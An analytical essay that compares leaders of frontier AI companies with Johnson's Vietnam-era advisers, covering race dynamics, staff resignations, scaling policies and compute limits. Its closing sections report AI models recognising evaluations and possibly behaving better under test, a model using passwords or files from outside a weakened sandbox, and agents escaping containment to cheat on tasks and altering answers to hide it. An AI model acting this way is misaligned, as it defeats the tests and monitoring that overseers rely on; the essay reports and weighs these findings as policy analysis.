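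How people win power may matter more than how able they are. Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than the rest. In six studies, Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012) found that people who overrated their abilities gained more status in groups because others mistook their confidence for competence. Kennedy's talent search, which on Halberstam's account favored men who made a strong impression quickly, could easily have selected for confidence as well as intelligence. If it did, Halberstam would be right about these men's failings but wrong to attribute them to brilliance.

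The argument about power is stronger when able people create the power they later use. McNamara didn't create his bombers, and a less able secretary of defense would have had the same ones. The atomic bomb depended more on ability, since a less able group of physicists at Los Alamos might not have built it by 1945.

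## Does the Vietnam account apply to frontier AI companies?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Like the physicists at Los Alamos, the people at these companies are creating a power that did not exist before. Their leaders are highly educated, say they want to benefit the whole world, and make decisions that could affect most of it. It is therefore easy to call them "the best and the brightest", after the title of Halberstam's book, but harder to apply his thesis to them. Few critics have compared these leaders with Johnson's advisers, so most of the parallel is an inference from what critics say about the companies alone.

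### Two comparisons with Vietnam

In May 2026, after students had booed several graduation speakers for mentioning AI, the investor Jason Calacanis drew a parallel with Vietnam. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the parallel went deeper. In *Could generative AI turn out to be the tech industry's Vietnam?*, he describes the war as a hugely expensive campaign, "fueled by arrogance," that continued for years despite the evidence and achieved nothing. He suspects the same is true of the trillions of dollars going into AI systems that still make things up and rarely repay the businesses that try them.

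The claim that AI achieves nothing does not fit what AI could do by 2026. In a comment published with a July statement by AI employees, the computer scientist Dawn Song said that tests showed AI agents discovering and exploiting weaknesses in real software. Marcus may still be right about the finances, since investors can lose a fortune on a technology that works. But Halberstam's question is about judgment, and poor judgment at an AI company could do harm whether the company fails or succeeds. The United States damaged its reputation by losing a war, but an AI company could do far more damage even if it built exactly what it intended, if people misused the system or its makers lost control of it.

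In *The AI arms race* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which might become "the bad guy itself." He cites the Vietnam War as the least controversial proof that the United States is not always a force for good. His comparison is closer to the history in one way, because a state with an army chose to fight in Vietnam and AI companies have no armies, but it doesn't help much in judging the people who build AI.

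### The companies' reasons for building

Anthropic has recently explained at length why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also wrote that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers," and that building it too fast is reckless.

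In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described how a company might make AI safer by joining the field. In what he calls a "Race to the Top," the company would publish safety methods that others could copy, and attract talented people by behaving responsibly, which would push its competitors to match it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He admits "a real tension," because the method works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

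OpenAI's 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity." These hopes may well be as sincere as Johnson's hopes for the Mekong. Officials with such plans found it hard to ask whether Vietnam might do better without them, and people who expect to cure most diseases could find it just as hard to ask whether the world would be better off without their company. Amodei does ask this about Anthropic, and argues that the company makes the overall risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist."

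### Founders who trusted themselves

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders come closest to Halberstam's complaint, though they don't mention Vietnam. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they recall that the founders of both companies feared what corporations such as Google and Meta would do with AI, and said that their own laboratories, "uniquely, could be trusted" to develop it in humanity's interest. Schneier and Sanders argue that the same market incentives then came to control both companies, which now protect their investors' future profits.

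But they blame incentives more than pride. "The problem isn't the people or the products, it's the system," they write, and they propose public ownership if the companies fail in the market. If they are right, humbler founders with the same investors would have ended up doing much the same thing. Pride could still explain why the founders expected to resist pressures that they thought would corrupt everyone else. That would be close to irony in Niebuhr's sense, since a real concern for safety would have drawn them into the race they feared. Amodei disputes that the market has captured Anthropic, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

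Other critics think that people who work on AI safety spend too much time with one another. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the journalist Celia Ford describes a field in which researchers at companies and nonprofits share a few funders, live in the same few cities and often date one another. She warns of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth." She also accuses company leaders of warning that AI could be catastrophic, then presenting themselves as the good guys who must build it before the bad guys do. Transformer's later article *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the field for traditionally excluding the public "by design."

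Some of Ford's readers thought the charge was outdated. One pointed out in *Transformer* that government institutes, startups, universities and independent researchers now work on AI safety too, and take very different approaches. Another mentioned a £15 million British grant program that had far more projects to choose from than it could fund. *Transformer* itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the circle Ford criticizes, so the circle evidently tolerates some criticism.

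A group's closeness is by itself weak evidence of bad judgment, because laboratory studies have given little support to Janis's idea that loyal groups make worse decisions. Ignorance did more harm in 1965, but staff at AI companies know how AI models work far better than Bundy knew Vietnam. Any important gaps in their knowledge are more likely to concern rival governments or how societies will react to AI. Such gaps would matter because the companies' case for building AI depends partly on what authoritarian states would do.

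### The premise that a rival will build it anyway

In Gelb and Betts's account, the rule not to lose kept presidents from leaving Vietnam. The belief that someone worse will build powerful AI anyway could work the same way, though this is an inference from their book, which is not about AI. A company that holds this belief has to keep up, and each new model looks like the minimum needed to avoid falling behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026), published in a small newsletter, argues that none of the companies can stop, for reasons that go back to their founding.

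The belief is strongest among people who think the first company to build artificial general intelligence will win for good. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby explains their reasoning. Once a model can write all the code for its successor, and that successor can write the next, progress becomes so fast that "nobody will ever catch you up." Mallaby thinks people at Anthropic hold this view particularly strongly, but he also mentions the argument that frictions would slow the process. Like the domino theory, the view treats a single loss as decisive. If a country could recover from coming second, losing would do much less harm.

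Some people have an interest in promoting the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." An essay in Lawfare questions whether anyone can win such a military race. It argues that a lasting win would require using the advantage to conquer or permanently disable the other side, or to threaten it with annihilation.

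In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. AI companies can be much surer that their competitors exist, because those competitors sell their models or give them away. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Chinese and open-source models are only a few months behind.

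Even if a careful company's rivals are real, joining them could raise the risk instead of lowering it. Suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if a careless company leads and a 6 percent chance if a careful one does. If the careful company enters, it has an even chance of leading, but the extra competition adds x percentage points to the risk whoever leads. The risk is then 8 + x percent, so entering lowers it only if x is less than 2. These numbers are invented, and the companies have published no such calculation.

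| Assumption | Risk if the careful company stays out | Risk if it enters | Entering lowers the risk if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 8% + x | 2 |
| Its example makes rivals more careful (8% instead of 10%) | 10% | 7% + x | 3 |
| It is less careful than it believes (8% instead of 6%) | 10% | 9% + x | 1 |
| Without it, rivals have only an 80% chance of building the technology | 8% | 8% + x | 0 |

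If a good example spreads, as Amodei expects, the careful company can speed up the field somewhat and still do good. Halberstam's argument would matter most if the company overrated its own care, as one would expect a proud team to do. But the assumption that the rival is certain to succeed matters even more in this example. If there is a one in five chance that nobody else would build the technology, entering can't lower the risk at all. The calculation leaves out AI's benefits, and nobody can measure any of these quantities well.

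The forecaster Eli Lifland rejects the premise that a pause is hopeless. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. His plan would test the premise much as Clark Clifford tested the domino theory, by finding out what other governments intended to do. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

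Amodei states a condition for leaving, which Johnson's advisers never did. He says he believes safe AI is possible, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." The promise is hard to check unless Anthropic says what evidence would change its mind. Similarly, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

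### Where the likeness weakens

Unlike McNamara, who kept his doubts from Congress for years, AI executives publish theirs. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei released "The Adolescence of Technology," a warning of about 20,000 words, in January 2026. The essay covered dangers including terrorism with biological weapons, dictatorship and mass unemployment. According to Quartz, its uncomfortable thesis was that AI is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down.

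The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days later. A warning that AI is the most consequential technology in history is also good news to investors. The timing doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, and the article itself finds hypocrisy too easy an explanation. A sincere warning can also be a sales pitch, and legislators can act on it either way.

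This candor is strong evidence against a simple version of Halberstam's thesis, in which the people in charge don't see the danger. It is much weaker evidence against Gelb and Betts, who argue that officials knew the odds were poor and went ahead because they thought the alternative was worse. Amodei argues similarly for building AI despite the dangers. One large difference is that Johnson expected his policy to go badly, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

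Power over AI is also more divided than power over the war was. Johnson could overrule everyone in the Cabinet Room, but no single executive controls the field of AI, and outsiders have begun to inspect some of the companies. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the removal, so they learned more about what was withheld than Congress did about the Pentagon's private estimates, but they still can't check the evidence.

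Rivals can push one another toward speed as well as care. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues, which suggests that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, safety work can even raise the risk by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner.

AI companies also learn from experiments much faster than Johnson's government learned from the war. Transformer quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, comparing three months of work on frontier AI to "three years in the rest of the world." Enthoven's studies of Vietnam came late, and a quick test of the attrition strategy in 1965 might have helped a lot. But fast experiments mostly show what today's models do, and can't show whether China would honor an agreement or how a much more capable model would behave.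 The speed also gives researchers a reason to skip outside review, which takes months.

Perhaps the clearest difference is that AI companies' own employees have publicly asked for a way to slow down. In July 2026, staff of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them eventually signed. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They warned that AI that does AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. By contrast, James Thomson published his criticism of the war only after he had left the White House.

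The executives followed in September, when Amodei called for a slower pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models' abilities, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thought the measure had serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. Even so, the two men were publicly discussing how far to go before stopping to check, a question that officials never settled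 in Vietnam.

An AI company can call for an industry-wide slowdown while speeding up its own work. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. One explanation, given in the employees' statement, is that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The nearest parallel in Johnson's government is probably McNamara, who kept recommending more troops after he had lost faith in the war. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

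### How much an analogy can carry

Johnson and his advisers misused historical comparisons themselves. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) draws on interviews and declassified papers to study the three that mattered most in 1965: Munich, Korea and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. He argues that officials used them to decide what to do, not merely to justify decisions they had already made. The Korean comparison suggested that American troops could save a southern state from a northern invader, and that China would enter the war if the Americans pushed too far. It also made officials more likely to overlook how much of the war in South Vietnam was a political struggle among the South Vietnamese.

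The Munich analogy made the stakes in Vietnam seem higher. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Senator Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him. Khong explains that people use such an analogy to judge all at once how much is at stake, what is right, what to do and whether it will work. The Munich analogy also assumes that a firm stand in 1938 would have stopped Hitler, which nobody can check.

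Calling AI "another Vietnam" has the same fault. It implies that the people in charge are arrogant and that their work will end badly, before anyone has looked at what they are doing. It also hides differences such as the profit motive, which Bundy and McNamara did not have in government. Cold War defense experts may be a closer match in that respect. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about scientists who advised the government and argued for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private. Matias found that the scientists' statements from 1968 could pass for statements about AI in 2026.

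American officials have repeatedly likened AI to the atomic bomb, and in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026), who writes on nuclear weapons policy, thinks such talk is misdirecting policy, and she uses the comparison more carefully by testing each part separately. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which kills directly, a released AI model causes harm later, when people use it maliciously. But she accepts that the head of an AI company, like an American president who can order a nuclear launch alone, can make a decision that could eventually harm millions of people. Vietnam supports the same worry, since Johnson heard Ball's objections twice in one day and was free to ignore them.

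A comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that many use it to warn or to see why an old policy would fail in new conditions. Several also admit that one history can't show what would have happened otherwise. The same limit applies to Vietnam, so we can use it to decide what to ask an AI company but not to predict what the company will do. Khong advises leaders in a crisis to reach their conclusions from the facts of the case, without mentioning Munich. Similarly, a critic who thinks AI executives overrate their judgment should be able to show this from what the companies have done, without mentioning McNamara.

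## What the record of AI companies shows about confidence, dissent and measurement

By the end of 2026, outsiders knew far more about the doubts inside frontier AI companies than Congress knew about McNamara's doubts in 1966. Several researchers had resigned and publicly explained why, and a British government institute had tested models before their release. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, so we learn little about Google DeepMind. Much of it also comes from people who had just quit.

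### Private belief and public statement

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and quotes him as saying, "I hear the same people express fear privately." McNamara similarly defended the Vietnam War in public while doubting it in private.

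Two of Coxon's colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him about the danger that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed the company was doing what it could, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced models, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

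Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low, in agreement with Anthropic's latest Risk Report. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him explaining that he worries about a future superintelligence, which might arise once AI systems improve themselves. The two judgments are consistent because they concern different systems. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years would be about 1 percent a year, but Hubinger evidently expects most of the danger to come later.

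Still, a company could truthfully report a low risk for one model after another while the danger its staff fear came closer. Officials in Vietnam had a similar problem, since each deployment looked acceptable on its own.

Unlike McNamara, who stayed silent, Hubinger gave a number under his own name, where any senator could read it. Axios's reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened, so Coxon may well be right that executives tone down their public remarks. But Amodei and others have warned of catastrophe many times, so the public and private remarks differ more in tone than in substance.

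Researchers at AI companies may find it harder to publish findings than to voice fears. The American Bazaar reports that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI frustrated that the company had allegedly become more hesitant to publish work critical of AI. Fortune (2024) had already quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, on a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of advanced AI. Both accounts come from people who had left the company, and neither includes the research itself. If they are right, the public hears OpenAI researchers' fears but not all of their findings, which would probably teach legislators more.

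The charge that such warnings are also advertising does not fit Coxon well. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he pointed out that he had nothing to gain by raising the company's value. The charge fits Hubinger and Marks a little better, since they stayed, but their statement that "we do not yet have a plan" seems unlikely to attract investors.

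These statements also count against Halberstam's explanation. People who think their industry has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and who admit they don't know how to prevent it, are not overconfident. Competition better explains why they continue.

Publishing a doubt doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon's warning was not new. McNamara's doubts might have shocked Congress in 1966 because nobody expected them, but by 2026 legislators had heard AI developers' doubts so often that they could easily treat them as normal industry talk.

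### Leaving and staying

Coxon's explanation of why worried people go on building AI differed by company. In the post that Calcalist quotes, he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race." His picture of OpenAI is close to Halberstam's account of Vietnam, and his picture of Anthropic is close to Gelb and Betts's. He had worked at both, but this is one man's impression of two large companies, and he had chosen to work at Anthropic after OpenAI.

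Before resigning, Coxon talked to many colleagues and found that they broadly agreed about the risk. In an interview that The Bhutanese carried, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted that the race was happening. They thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

Coxon's account differs somewhat from James Thomson's effectiveness trap, in which officials kept quiet because they hoped to have more influence later. Coxon says his colleagues had stopped expecting to influence the race at all. Some could also speak freely without leaving, as Hubinger and Marks did. But fatalism keeps people in their jobs just as well as ambition does, and it may be harder to argue with because a fatalist isn't planning to object later.

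Coxon's suggestions for dealing with the danger are thin as policy but go beyond fatalism, although Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he never says what anyone should do. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, Coxon thought a recent "warning shot" might make it easier for the leading American companies to agree on a pace, and that in extreme circumstances they might have to stop improving their models for a while.

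David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in The Atlantic on October 3, citing the company's working habits more than the risk of extinction. He had led the safety reports for twelve launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error," releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

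Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to be careful enough, "but other people do." In his time at OpenAI he "never encountered a colleague" who had experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him calling his colleagues smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices" while the company "sprints from one launch to the next."

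This criticism is closer to Halberstam's than any other from inside the companies. In both cases, able people made decisions without specialists they could have consulted. The McCarthy-era purges had removed many such specialists from Washington, whereas OpenAI seems never to have hired them. Its leaders may have assumed that people brilliant at machine learning could work out safety for themselves. They may also have been in a hurry, the explanation Robinson stresses. He said he and his colleagues were so busy that they seldom had a chance even to consider big changes.

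His remedy has limits. An engineer from a nuclear plant could probably have helped OpenAI isolate its test systems properly. She would be less help with the problem Hubinger describes, because reactor engineers understand how reactors fail, and nobody has yet run a superintelligence to learn how one fails.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The company had some evidence for this, since Constantin reports that it had shelved the launch of a model called Astra that same week after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Giving up a launch is expensive, and Johnson's government never canceled a major deployment because of a bad forecast. OpenAI also promised better security in its test environments, more work with outside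 evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behavior. The reply did not address Robinson's point about whom OpenAI hires.

Other departures of safety staff from OpenAI in 2026 are harder to interpret. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the company put its safety and research teams under a single leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The reorganization could give safety staff more say in how OpenAI trains its models, or it could make them easier to overrule.

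In early October the company also confirmed that it had parted with three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that the public needed to know what kind of information it was. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, includes both statements. Achiam accepted that safety researchers can't be free to reveal every technical secret. Outsiders who don't know what the three did can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting its technology or punishing dissent. Other employees can't easily tell either, and that uncertainty alone might make them more cautious.

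### Bengio's appeal

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to quit. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published in *Transformer*, addresses the researchers he trained. Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of "making the next model easier to ship."

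The case for staying depends largely on who would replace the people who left. The Algorithmic Bridge describes employees who go to work because they believe AI will kill everyone without them. McNamara seems to have felt similarly when he thought nobody else was better placed to resist further escalation. A careful researcher's departure could make her company's next model more dangerous if a careless one replaces her, but staying could do more harm than leaving if her work mainly helps the company release that model sooner.

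Bengio offers no measurements to decide between these possibilities, and it is unclear where he could get them. OpenAI has lost many safety leaders, and its agents caused serious incidents in 2026. Perhaps the departures weakened its safeguards, or perhaps the leaders left because the safeguards were already weak. But the company shelved Astra after most of those departures, so it had kept some ability to refuse a launch.

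Bengio also has an interest in the answer. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it lacked time "and people like you." This doesn't make him wrong, and it means a researcher can leave Anthropic and keep working on the same problem. Thomson's colleagues mostly lacked that option, because an official who left Johnson's White House had no other government to advise.

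By his own account, he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe." His case is useful evidence about able people because he is one of the most accomplished scientists in the field, and his ability did not protect him. But he blames his attachment to his work, which people of ordinary talent feel too. Barry Staw's business students made the same sort of mistake over a division they had picked ten minutes earlier.

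When Bengio discusses the companies rather than himself, he blames competition. In a talk that year, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said that they race "even when they're led by people with goodwill," because those that don't will disappear. He wanted democracies to make rules for all of them. This is slightly at odds with his appeal to individuals. If companies must race to survive, whoever leads them, a few hundred resignations won't stop them, though the resignations might persuade a government to write the rules.

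Anyone deciding whether to leave might ask what outsiders would learn from the resignation. Congress would have learned something new if McNamara had resigned in 1966. Coxon's warning about extinction was already familiar by 2026, but his description of his colleagues' fatalism was newer, as was Robinson's remark about the missing engineers. People who stay can publish opinions, but they are less likely to describe in public how their company really works.

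### Promises under pressure

Anthropic once had the kind of limit that Johnson's government never set. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until it had fixed them. Under this policy, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon.

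In version 3 of the policy, dated February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. The new text separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, one of which Hubinger cited.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that its example would encourage regulation, but the federal government had turned against regulating AI. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the best government hackers, were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that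 stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

According to *Time*, Anthropic would still delay a model if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In a close race, the first condition may never be met. Two evenly matched companies would both proceed if each were willing to delay only when it was ahead.

This closely resembles Vietnam. Johnson's advisers could always say that leaving would make things worse, and they never decided how much loss would make them leave anyway. Anthropic did set a similar limit in advance, but gave it up when keeping it threatened to hurt the company. In its defense, Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons, whereas Johnson hid his change of policy at a midday press conference. A promise that a company no longer expects to keep also misleads everyone who relies on it. Incentives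 explain Anthropic's new policy much better than brilliance does, since the company's main argument is about what its competitors would do.

OpenAI made less definite promises and also came under pressure to move faster. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a spokesperson who said that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous," and a former employee who found safety work so "siloed" that it was never clear which promises OpenAI had made or whether it had kept them. If people inside could not tell, outsiders had little chance of holding OpenAI to its promises. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to* quotes a memo from a year later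 in which Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff that it was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly."

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, starts from the same problem as Anthropic's new policy but concludes, more hopefully, that governments could help all the companies slow down together. It does not call for an immediate pause, which probably helps explain why so many people still working at the companies could sign it. Around the beginning of October, AI executives met President Trump and signed a pledge to add safety controls, which was much weaker than what the employees had asked for. TechCrunch, as Bot Mutiny recounts, described the pledge as hastily written and not binding.

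An agreement to slow down needs something that everyone can measure. Computing power used in training is the obvious candidate, because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses this measure and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Kaplan's December 2026 paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives good reason to doubt that such a line would hold. He revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He wrote that better methods had contributed more to recent gains than extra computing power had.

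A fixed limit on training computation could quickly go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. In two years, a company could stay just under the limit and still build a model that would take about 36 times as much computation today. Regulators would have to lower the limit every year or measure models' abilities directly.

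Anthropic has an interest in the outcome of this argument, since it builds models with relatively little computing and a limit on computing might constrain it. But Kaplan published figures that the company had kept private, which showed that outsiders' estimates were wrong. Enthoven's office did similar work on attrition in 1967, when it showed that the Army's main measure could not be used to judge whether the strategy would succeed. The generals ignored Enthoven, and it's too early to know whether anyone will use Kaplan's figures.

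### What the tests measure

Companies and governments could measure a model's abilities and behavior directly by testing it, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, described a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute reported that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

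A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may behave as it would anyway. But the suspicion sometimes affects behavior. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a technical report from September 2025, Anthropic described experiments that weakened internal patterns associated with recognizing a test. With some of these changes, the model misbehaved more often.

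The effect on the results could be large. If testers run 1,000 scenarios, see no dangerous behavior and can count every scenario, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the scenarios it mistook for real use are evidence of how it would behave in real use. The table shows the highest rate of dangerous behavior in real use that would be consistent with a perfect score, at the same level of confidence.

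| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Scenarios that still count | Highest rate consistent with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 96% | 40 | 7% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |

The real position is probably better than the worst case, but no one knows by how much. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported in November that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed testing environment), the model used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Much of this apparent improvement may be real, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its real-world behavior harder to predict.

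The arithmetic of attrition is a better comparison for these tests than the body count. It assumed that the enemy would go on fighting in the same way whatever the Americans did. In both cases the measurement depends on behavior that the subject can change. The body count went wrong mainly because officers had reasons to exaggerate it, whereas these tests can mislead even when every tester is honest. But Anthropic and the British institute publish the flaw themselves, while Westmoreland's command kept the militia out of its estimates to protect an image of success.

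Anyone building AI models would face the technical problem of models recognizing tests, so neither brilliance nor incentives explains it. Incentives matter more to how long a company tests its models and which outside examiners it admits. Nairobi Law Monthly recounts a Financial Times report from September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. The refusal did not last, since the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but a company that can choose when to admit an examiner has considerable control over what the public learns.

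Testing itself has also become risky. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and had altered their answers to hide it. Companies therefore need to monitor their models during tests as well as after release. In October METR published an outside review that found gaps in how OpenAI monitored the agents it used internally. OpenAI responded that it now monitors all trial-and-error training and all evaluations of its most capable models.
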